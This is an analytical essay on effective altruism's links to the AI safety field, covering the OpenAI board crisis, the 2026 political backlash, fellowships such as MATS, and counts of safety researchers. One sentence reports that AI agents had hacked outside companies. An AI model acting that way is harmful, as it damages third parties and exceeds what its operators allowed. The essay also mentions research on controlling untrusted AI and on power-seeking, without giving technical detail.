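A year after FTX failed, effective altruism was in the news again because of OpenAI. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to put its mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit ahead of its investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

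Two of the four had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner of CSET had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had also given Holden Karnofsky a board seat, which he held until 2021.

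Many commentators saw Altman's dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to wreck a successful company because they feared its product, but the evidence for that is weak. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, and a law firm that OpenAI's new board relied on concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. Still, OpenAI had given the board the power to put its mission above profit, and two directors came from a movement known for fearing advanced AI. Even investors who didn't believe there had been a plot could wonder whether such directors were a business risk.

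The dispute did not visibly change how many Americans knew about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans a month before it and again the following summer, and genuine awareness stayed at a few per cent or less. The dispute's effect on opinion inside AI companies is much harder to establish. It is also hard to attribute any particular organisation's change of language to the dispute, because FTX had already given all these organisations a reason to be careful.

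### New names and old connections

Anthropic's leaders have been the most explicit about not belonging to effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several of their statements. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who works on the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude, described effective altruism as "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member.

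An organisation can move away from the name and still have long-standing personal ties to effective altruism. madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek article relaying *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts Dario Amodei 43rd on the list of signatories of Giving What We Can's pledge. He signed in 2010, as an unknown graduate student, and wrote that giving away a significant part of his income was fundamental to his mission of making the world better. At least 50 current and former employees, investors and leaders of Anthropic have taken the same pledge, including his co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, now works at the company.

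Amodei signed the pledge to give away a tenth of his income before the December 2011 vote that gave effective altruism its name, so he could hardly have been joining a movement called that. People can also keep the pledge while rejecting most of what effective altruists think about AI. Fifty people, some of them investors, are few compared with the staff of a large company. But the pledge shows that some of Anthropic's founders shared the movement's central practice, whatever they call themselves. Their denials are about the label and leave open how far the movement's ideas shaped the company.

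Open Philanthropy's change of name is a weak example of distancing, because its old name didn't mention effective altruism. When it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it wanted to work with many more donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that it chose "coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is attached to. Reputation may also have mattered, since a new donor might prefer a name with no history. The organisation kept its main funders and went on paying for AI safety. Ten months after the change, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) still described it as linked to effective altruism.

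A deeper reason is that the people doing the work have changed. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement, whose conference she first attended in 2017, but thinks AI safety is becoming a separate one. She writes that AI safety has its own courses and fellowships, and that many people join because they care about AI. Most of those she knows work on concrete subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and the enforcement of export controls, and many would rather not be called "AI safety" either. Olvera is describing people she knows, so her account doesn't show how common this is across the field. If she is right, part of the field has stopped using the effective altruism name because its newer members were never part of that movement.

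### The attack of autumn 2026

Until 2026, safety organisations worried that the effective altruism name might remind a donor or official of Bankman-Fried. In September 2026 the United States government began to treat effective altruism as an opponent. According to The Standard, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 100 million times. Days later Dario Amodei published a long essay arguing that the risks of AI warranted a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development, after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

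President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the safety push "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Outside government, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

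The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it from outside the government. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network.

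Some of this is based on fact. Effective altruists paid for much of the early work on the risks of advanced AI and steered people into it, and some of them work on shrimp welfare. "Foreigners over citizens" is inaccurate, because the movement starts from the idea that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The adviser was exaggerating a real disagreement, since giving foreigners equal weight already conflicts with the views of an "America First" government.

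The administration's argument about policy deserves more attention than its insults. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly his AI czar, says that organisations linked to effective altruism make up a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation that would weaken the United States against its competitors. Officials worry most about China. Whether regulation would have that effect is a serious question, and it is fair to ask who funds the people lobbying for it. But the effect of regulation doesn't depend on whether its supporters are effective altruists, and the movement can't account for most of the public's concern. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. According to Rethink Priorities' figures, only one or two in a hundred could have explained effective altruism a year earlier.

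The attack also shows how little Anthropic had gained by disowning the label. Its leaders had disowned it long before September, but the memo cited their friendships, marriage and past instead. Anthropic had other troubles with the White House too. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that staff had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Sources also pointed to his politics. These other grievances make it hard to say how much harm the connection to effective altruism did by itself.

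Hostility also came from outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in late November, accuses effective altruists of sending more and more of their money to one another. It also reports an uproar after Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda and a convicted fraudster. These critics object to the power of rich donors, whereas the administration objects to limits on AI companies, so a safety organisation could not satisfy both by changing its position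 on regulation.

Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, makes a more general objection in La Nación's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, an Associated Press interview with Singer. She argues that "earning to give" excuses any way of making money as long as the right people give it away afterwards, and may deepen the problems that charities exist to solve. Her criticism applies both to Bankman-Fried and to someone who gets rich at an AI company they consider dangerous.

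The movement's defenders mostly reply that critics mistake one part of it for the whole. Singer told the Associated Press that it was "a complete mischaracterization" to treat effective altruism as all about AI safety, and that AI safety was not the larger part of the movement. Olvera cites GiveWell's estimate that the movement has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

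These are good answers to the charge that effective altruism is a front for AI "doomers", but they are less useful for judging how much AI safety depends on the movement. Even if only a small share of effective altruist money went to AI, it could still pay for a large share of AI safety work, because global health charities can absorb far larger sums.

Robinson also denied that the movement was in retreat. "We're on an up right now," he said in November, pointing to attendance at its New York conference the month before. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain effective altruism to newly curious people. He has an interest in saying so, and the Khaleej Times article gives no attendance figures. Olvera, by contrast, wrote in October that much of the movement was keeping quiet.

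Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, published in Singer's newsletter, claims that most people familiar with effective altruism support it. In the Rethink Priorities survey of early 2025, 65 to 70 per cent of those who knew about the movement did view it favourably, but they were a tiny and unusually educated group, and the survey took place more than a year before the administration's campaign. Among people who had never heard of the movement, 67 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans liked the idea when it was described to them. Republican approval had already fallen more than Democratic approval since 2024. The gap between the parties gives a safety organisation that needs votes from both in Congress a reason to avoid the name, even if the movement is growing.

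## How people enter the field

Ten years ago, students usually reached AI safety through effective altruism. Now they can go from a machine-learning degree to a safety job without attending an effective altruism event.

### The older and newer routes

On the older route, a student came across the argument about existential risk in a university effective altruism group, then got career advice from 80,000 Hours. An adviser talked through the options and introduced the student to people in the field, and the organisation's job board listed vacancies. According to 80,000 Hours, its advisers held 284 calls in 2020 and 1,423 in 2022. Students on this route made the moral commitment first and often learned the technical skills afterwards.

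In the newer route, students who already study machine learning join a campus AI safety group or take a course, such as the ones BlueDot runs. They then apply for a research fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises them for about three months. If it goes well, they leave with a paper and a reference from someone employers know, and use both to get a job.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, covers many of these programmes, including SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal, ARENA, Astra and Anthropic's own fellowship. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, which the host calls the largest of them. (MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host has donated to MATS.)

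Nina Panickssery's career closely follows the later steps. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* says she joined the program in the summer of 2023 under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Her paper on steering the language model Llama 2 won an award at a leading computational-linguistics conference in 2024. Anthropic then hired her, and she has since supervised fellows herself. Wes Gurnee took the steps in a different order. He finished his doctorate at MIT after his fellowship and then joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS.

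The two routes overlap, because people who entered by the older one built much of the newer one. In 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran MATS, which was then called SERI MATS. One former head of the initiative had also run Stanford's effective altruism group, and later helped set up safety groups in Boston. Fellows' biographies also rarely show whether they encountered effective altruism before machine learning.

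### Evidence from campuses

In a much-discussed 2023 comparison, that former Stanford organiser wrote that safety programmes at MIT had drawn about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, with similar outreach. The gap was even wider among applicants with relevant skills. Around two dozen students with substantial research experience or top results in international competitions took part in the safety programmes, but very few such students took part in the effective altruism ones. The pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though the organiser guessed that the ratios there were slightly lower.

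This ratio comes from one organiser's account, which doesn't include the number of applications. ChatGPT launched and FTX collapsed during that year, so it was an unusually good time to recruit for AI safety and a bad time to recruit for effective altruism.

The organiser had doubts too. The safety groups were too new and the samples too small to show whether the applicants would go on to do useful work. A strong ethical commitment might do more than excitement about AI to change someone's career. Many of the people the organiser expected to have the most impact had joined effective altruism first and switched to AI later, and might never have joined a safety group. Students might also find the subject on their own, since AI was constantly in the news. The organiser also worried that past field-building had sped up AI development more than it had helped alignment.

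The comparison is decent evidence that technical students prefer a group about AI to a group about altruism. It is much weaker evidence about careers, because applying to a student programme takes an evening, far less than the years needed to change career. Still, the MATS fellowship aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups in 2023 because the groups had grown.

### How the student groups and their funders split

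From mid-2022 Open Philanthropy funded effective altruism and AI safety student groups through a single programme. At the end of 2024 it kept the safety groups and handed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a similar programme before 2022 and already gave organisers mentoring and retreats. Open Philanthropy said that its opinion of student groups hadn't changed, and that small grants to them took more attention than its staff could give. The split therefore looks more like an administrative change than a decision to separate AI safety from effective altruism.

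Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates to organise effective altruism or AI safety groups, though graduate students running safety groups could still receive a stipend. American undergraduates had typically earned $21 to $27 an hour. Student societies rarely pay their organisers, and Open Philanthropy didn't want students who were already explaining unconventional ideas to have to defend their wages as well. One critic replied that because organising can help people get jobs in the field, leaving it unpaid favours students with family money. Another objected that if paying organisers did the most good per dollar, dropping the pay for the sake of appearances went against what the groups were supposed to teach.

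In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and passed most of the safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that builds up the AI safety field. Kairos combined the money with its own mentoring in a new programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group gets $500 at first, then a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. Kairos said groups would receive about as much as before. It accepts only groups that focus on AI safety or policy, and sends effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. A safety group and an effective altruism group on the same campus, which may share members, now apply to different organisations for money and advice. Kairos also runs SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors, so members of a safety group can move on to research through the same organisation.

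80,000 Hours has moved from effective altruism in general towards AI safety. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 while also advising people on nuclear war, global health and many other problems. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new work would mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its staff thought that AGI might arrive within a decade, before governments had settled the rules for it, and that too few people were working on the dangers. In early 2026 it changed the announcement's original phrase, "AGI by 2030", to "within the next decade", because it had come to think that 2030 to 2035 was more likely than any earlier date.

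80,000 Hours keeps its old articles online but now publishes little that is unrelated to AI, sets a higher bar for listing non-AI jobs, and does less to build the effective altruism community. It admitted that other causes would be more neglected as a result. Asked whether its values had changed, it answered "No — not at all" and said that the principles of effective altruism still deeply informed its values.

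80,000 Hours has been the main way into effective altruism. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59 per cent said it was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. According to the same 80,000 Hours review, its marketers have begun to target "AI-first" audiences, and its advisers offer calls to talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety. It also revived a headhunting service, which by mid-2025 had carried out 491 searches for employers and had influenced 24 known hires. Someone can now discover 80,000 Hours through a video about AI and get a job through its headhunters with little exposure to effective altruism, though the people running the service still hold to the movement's principles. This could be described as AI safety leaving effective altruism, judging by the people helped, or as effective altruism turning into AI safety, judging by the staff.

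### MATS as a worked case

MATS began with a pilot in late 2021, when about five people nominated from a safety course tried doing research under supervision. Kidd was one of them. The numbers of fellows and of researchers willing to supervise them have both grown since, as these five cohorts show.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 |
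| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 (offers) | about 100 |

The first four rows come from MATS publications (*Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, a retrospective and *Summer 2025*). The number of fellows roughly quadrupled in four years while the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold, so the ratio of fellows to mentors fell from more than four in 2022 to little more than one in 2026. MATS also increased the frequency of its fellowships, to three a year in 2026.

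The mentors' employers have changed as well. In summer 2022 they included OpenAI, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, EleutherAI and Aligned AI. For summer 2026, MATS advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several safety non-profits. Students can see from these lists the range of employers a fellowship might lead to, though not what share of mentors work at companies. MATS first stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and the programme now describes its subjects as alignment, transparency and security.

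About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026. The number of applicants had grown from 878 in three cohorts, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. Roughly one applicant in eighteen received an offer. A language model helped screen and score the applications, and the mentors then ranked the candidates they wanted.

In three earlier MATS cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Everything in the applications together explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS must therefore be turning away many people who would have done well. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, so applicants who already know people in the field have an advantage.

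Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median MATS fellow is 27. About a fifth have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15 per cent already have a doctorate. The oldest fellow in the most recent cohort was between 55 and 60. MATS describes roughly half the fellows as "international", which may mean they come from outside the United States.

MATS recruits well beyond effective altruism. It sponsored NeurIPS and advertised its 2026 programme on a mailing list for computational linguists. It also wants people with backgrounds in national security and biosecurity. These recruiting efforts don't show how many fellows consider themselves effective altruists.

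Fellows in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and meals, so someone with no savings could try safety research for twelve weeks. A research manager helps each fellow plan the project and keep it moving. About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months with further funding, and do much of their publishable work in that period.

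### What became of the fellows

By January 2026, 446 people had been through MATS, and MATS said that about 80 per cent of alumni worked in AI safety or security. Other MATS announcements make clear that the 80 per cent covers only people who graduated before 2025. Because the 2025 cohorts were large, 80 per cent of 446, or 357, is not a reliable count of alumni working in the field. On the podcast, Kidd applied the 80 per cent to all 446 and spoke of permanent jobs, then added that some of these alumni were independent researchers living on grants.

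By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and it reported that 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 were working in safety or security. The fall from 80 per cent could equally mean that jobs had become harder to find or that the 2025 graduates had had less time to look, especially as many of them would have spent up to a year on the funded extension. The two percentages cover different groups, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

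MATS alumni have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, university groups and non-profits such as METR. About a tenth have co-founded an AI safety start-up. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the winter of 2022–23, runs Apollo Research. He says it would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because the founders got to know and trust one another there.

Some people in the field doubt that every such job is a success. In a discussion by MATS of its 2023–24 cohort, a commenter asked whether preparing staff for the companies building the most powerful AI was the best use of a training programme. Someone replied that some fellows may want the money and status, but most seemed strongly committed to reducing the risks. Anyone who thinks that safety teams mainly help these companies sell their products would not count a large part of the 75 per cent as successes,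 even if MATS's figure is accurate.

MATS has also surveyed its alumni. In 2024, 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46 per cent. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 replied, according to MATS. The second survey is larger but not necessarily more representative, because former fellows with good safety jobs have more reason to answer an email from MATS than those who left the field.

If 80 per cent of the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey had worked in safety, the true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but any share in between is consistent with the survey. The range may be wider for 2025. If MATS wrote to all 446 people in its January count, only about 28 per cent replied, and the same calculation gives a range of 22 to 94 per cent. The published 80 per cent may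 not depend on either survey, because MATS could have looked up most of its alumni online.

The analysis of the 2025 survey is unsigned. It is part of a larger set, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which is marked only with the date it was generated, 10 May 2026. The set draws on applications and mentors' private evaluations, so it very probably comes from MATS or someone working for it, though this is unconfirmed. The analysis includes the caveat that the survey was voluntary and attracted engaged and successful alumni.

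Its employment figures, however, are not safe to use. The written summary gives the share of respondents at safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort, but the table above it gives 83 to 100 per cent. In the table, all 18 respondents from the newest cohort also count as working at a frontier lab (a company like OpenAI or Anthropic), which is hard to believe of people who had barely finished the programme. Somebody probably coded the answers wrongly.

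The alumni's opinions of what helped them are more informative. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The analysis gives more weight to contacts and credentials than to skill, which is fair if the last three answers are combined (75 mentions), though one person may account for several of those mentions. On this evidence, a fellowship teaches people to do research and also helps them show employers that they are capable.

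### What employers want

Employers highly value that second service. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many organisations had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few people before the work suffers. Organisations therefore tend to hire people who can already work almost independently, a skill that is difficult for beginners to learn without supervision.

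Employers rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone they trust, than on degrees, interviews or even publications, because a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so employers learn much less from a professor's letter than from a measured opinion by a well-known safety researcher. This reliance on trusted references limits how open the newer route is. A machine-learning student no longer needs to know any effective altruists, but still needs the good opinion of someone in a fairly small circle of safety researchers that effective altruism helped to form.

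The frontier companies divide safety work into research and implementation. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers build them into products without making the products worse at following instructions or writing code. Companies mostly fill the implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship is a poor way to get one. For policy jobs, interviewees wanted people who had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how a policy gets made, and were unlikely to learn this from reading.

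Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and he held fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. MATS also chose whom to interview and has an interest in hearing that fellowships are essential. But employers told it that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some would have preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

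Employers also expected AI to change whom they hire. They most wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on somebody else's research agenda. Interviewees thought AI systems would do much of that work within two to five years, and that employers would need fewer junior people for it. They expected to look instead for people who could choose a good problem, manage others and recognise bad AI-written code. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted poor code without question.

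If they are right, many students on the newer route are training for the jobs most likely to disappear. MATS has begun to adapt by opening a track for people who want to found organisations and, in August 2026, launching a residency that supports researchers for six to 24 months. Neither will have room for everyone who wants to join the field. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year, while the number of people working in the field was growing by about 25 per cent.

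## Where safety researchers work

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 on technical research and 100 on other work such as policy and advocacy. His next count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), put the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. More than half of the technical staff on his list work at independent organisations, most of which are devoted to AI safety. Only about one in seven works at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. The list almost certainly understates the companies' share, and a better count might show that they are the largest employers in the field.

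### How McAleese counted

McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE. He searched for safety organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web research tool, and Ryan Kidd of MATS gave him more data. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its FTEs. For the big companies, he relied partly on their research agendas and papers. He tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

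An exponential curve fitted to McAleese's figures for 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21 per cent a year in technical FTEs, or a doubling about every three and a half years. This understates the growth, because his early figures are too high. He had a staff estimate for each organisation only for 2025 and assumed that it had been that size since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. A reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the whole field were then researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

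The headline figures of 300 and 600 imply growth of 26 per cent a year, but the 2025 list includes organisations that were missing from the 2022 one. In McAleese's 2025 table, the organisations that already existed in 2022 total 386 FTEs at the sizes listed there. Growth from 386 to 604 would be only 16 per cent a year, which is too low because most of those organisations were smaller in 2022. Kidd's estimate of about 25 per cent a year for the whole field is close to McAleese's, but the two shared data, so the estimates aren't fully independent.

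The non-technical figures are harder to compare. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years would be growth of 71 per cent a year, but McAleese's own fit gives about 30 per cent, so much of the increase probably comes from a longer list. He also found that the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar had risen from 45 to over 300. Researchers choose their own tags, so some may have added this one without changing their work.

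Another reader noticed that McAleese's later estimates for past years were consistently higher than his earlier ones, as if he kept finding people he had missed. If that is still happening, the true number of technical FTEs in 2025 would be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily.

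### The split by employer

McAleese's technical table lists what each organisation works on but not what type of employer it is. In the split below, university groups belong to a university or are led by a university academic, and government bodies are run by a state. Everything else except the frontier companies counts as independent, including start-ups and people working alone.

| Employer | Active entries | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
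|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organisations and individuals | 44 | 332 | 55% | METR (31), Apart Research (30), Goodfire (29) |
| University groups | 16 | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), David Krueger's group (15) |
| Frontier companies | 4 | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% | |

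An earlier version of the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced them with a single entry of 30, and his active total fell from 620 to 604. A few entries, such as a student team at Harvard with five FTEs, are hard to classify, but moving them would barely change the split.

The independent group includes both companies, such as Goodfire, which sells interpretability research, and non-profits, such as METR. Constellation (a shared workplace), MATS and the London Initiative for AI Safety together account for 48 FTEs, though they mainly train or host researchers. MATS has only 20 FTEs in the table, so most of its 98 fellows from summer 2025 can't be in the count.

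The independent organisations are also young. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 40 per cent, and most of those FTEs are at independent organisations.

Governments employ more of the non-technical staff. The non-technical table totals 489 FTEs, of which the European Union's AI Office has 50, the UK AI Security Institute 25 and its American counterpart 10, or 17 per cent together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 each, and Anthropic isn't listed.

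### What the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only the people at AI safety organisations and so missed others working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research full-time without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed. His total excludes, to use his example, someone who spends part of the week testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest working on new alignment methods.

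The conference papers support the objection, since 804 of the safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. If the 131 university FTEs in McAleese's table had written all of those papers, each would have written about six in a year. Many of the writers must work in places he doesn't list, even if they spend only part of their time on safety.

Some of McAleese's guesses about organisations he does list are also too low or too high. The CHAI researcher put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, against 10 in the table. The non-technical table gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of transformative AI.

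The company figures are the least convincing. The table lists 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI, half as many as at METR. It lists 30 at Google DeepMind, though one reader believed the company's safety team had more than 40 people. When another reader was surprised by how low Anthropic's figure was, McAleese said he might be underestimating fast-growing companies. He also pointed out that many employees who spend only some of their time on safety could add up to a significant number of FTEs.

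Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, gave a larger figure. The companies had declined to tell Olson how many safety staff they employed, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to find out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times McAleese's figure.

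Glass.ai's count was broader than McAleese's. It included security work, efforts to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report software faults for a reward, who may not be employees. But a search of public profiles will miss staff whose job titles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which would look better with a higher number, all said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

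Replacing McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Glass.ai's 373 raises the technical total to 892, of which the frontier companies have 42 per cent and the independent organisations 37 per cent. This calculation favours the companies because it uses a wider definition for them than for everyone else. Under McAleese's definition, the companies would need more than 332 researchers to overtake the independent organisations, nearly four times as many as he counted there. Independent organisations may therefore still employ more researchers, while the companies probably employ more people who work on safety in a broad sense.

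Any figure for the companies also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The article doesn't give the number of new staff who work on safety. If safety teams grew by 21 per cent a year, their share of a company growing this fast would shrink.

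Headcount is also becoming a weaker guide to how much safety work a company does. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the same filing process, that Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to run experiments and automate evaluations and safety audits.

### What company teams work on

Safety researchers at the frontier companies can study the most capable models before anyone else, but their employers have commercial reasons to prefer some subjects. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and sorted the papers by main subject.

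| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous skills | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Papers on human feedback mostly build on the method that companies use to train chatbots. As a model gets more capable, people find it harder to judge its answers, so researchers look for ways to help them. In one approach, two AI systems debate and a person decides which is right. In another, a weak model supervises a much stronger one, to simulate people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A company that solved this problem would have a safer model and probably a better product.

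Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to do safety research: protecting its reputation, complying with regulation and making its models more useful. They expected these incentives to remain weak for model organisms, safety among several AI systems and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs of how they will behave). They concluded that progress on these subjects might be slow without support from governments, universities or philanthropists. Independent organisations therefore matter out of proportion to their share of the jobs. Redwood Research, a non-profit with ten FTEs in McAleese's table, specialised in control, on which Delaney and colleagues counted no publications from the three companies.

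The count of 80 papers leaves out research that companies keep private because it would help competitors or people trying to defeat their safeguards, as well as work that employees never write up. It also ends in mid-2024. Delaney and colleagues later corrected an error in the code that had omitted relevant papers from the first version.

### How OpenAI reorganised its safety staff

A company can also break up a safety team at short notice. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who had worked on the paper "AI Safety Gridworlds" at DeepMind. Within a year both had left, Leike had publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and the company had dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.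 Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on safety.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and moved the team's senior staff elsewhere.

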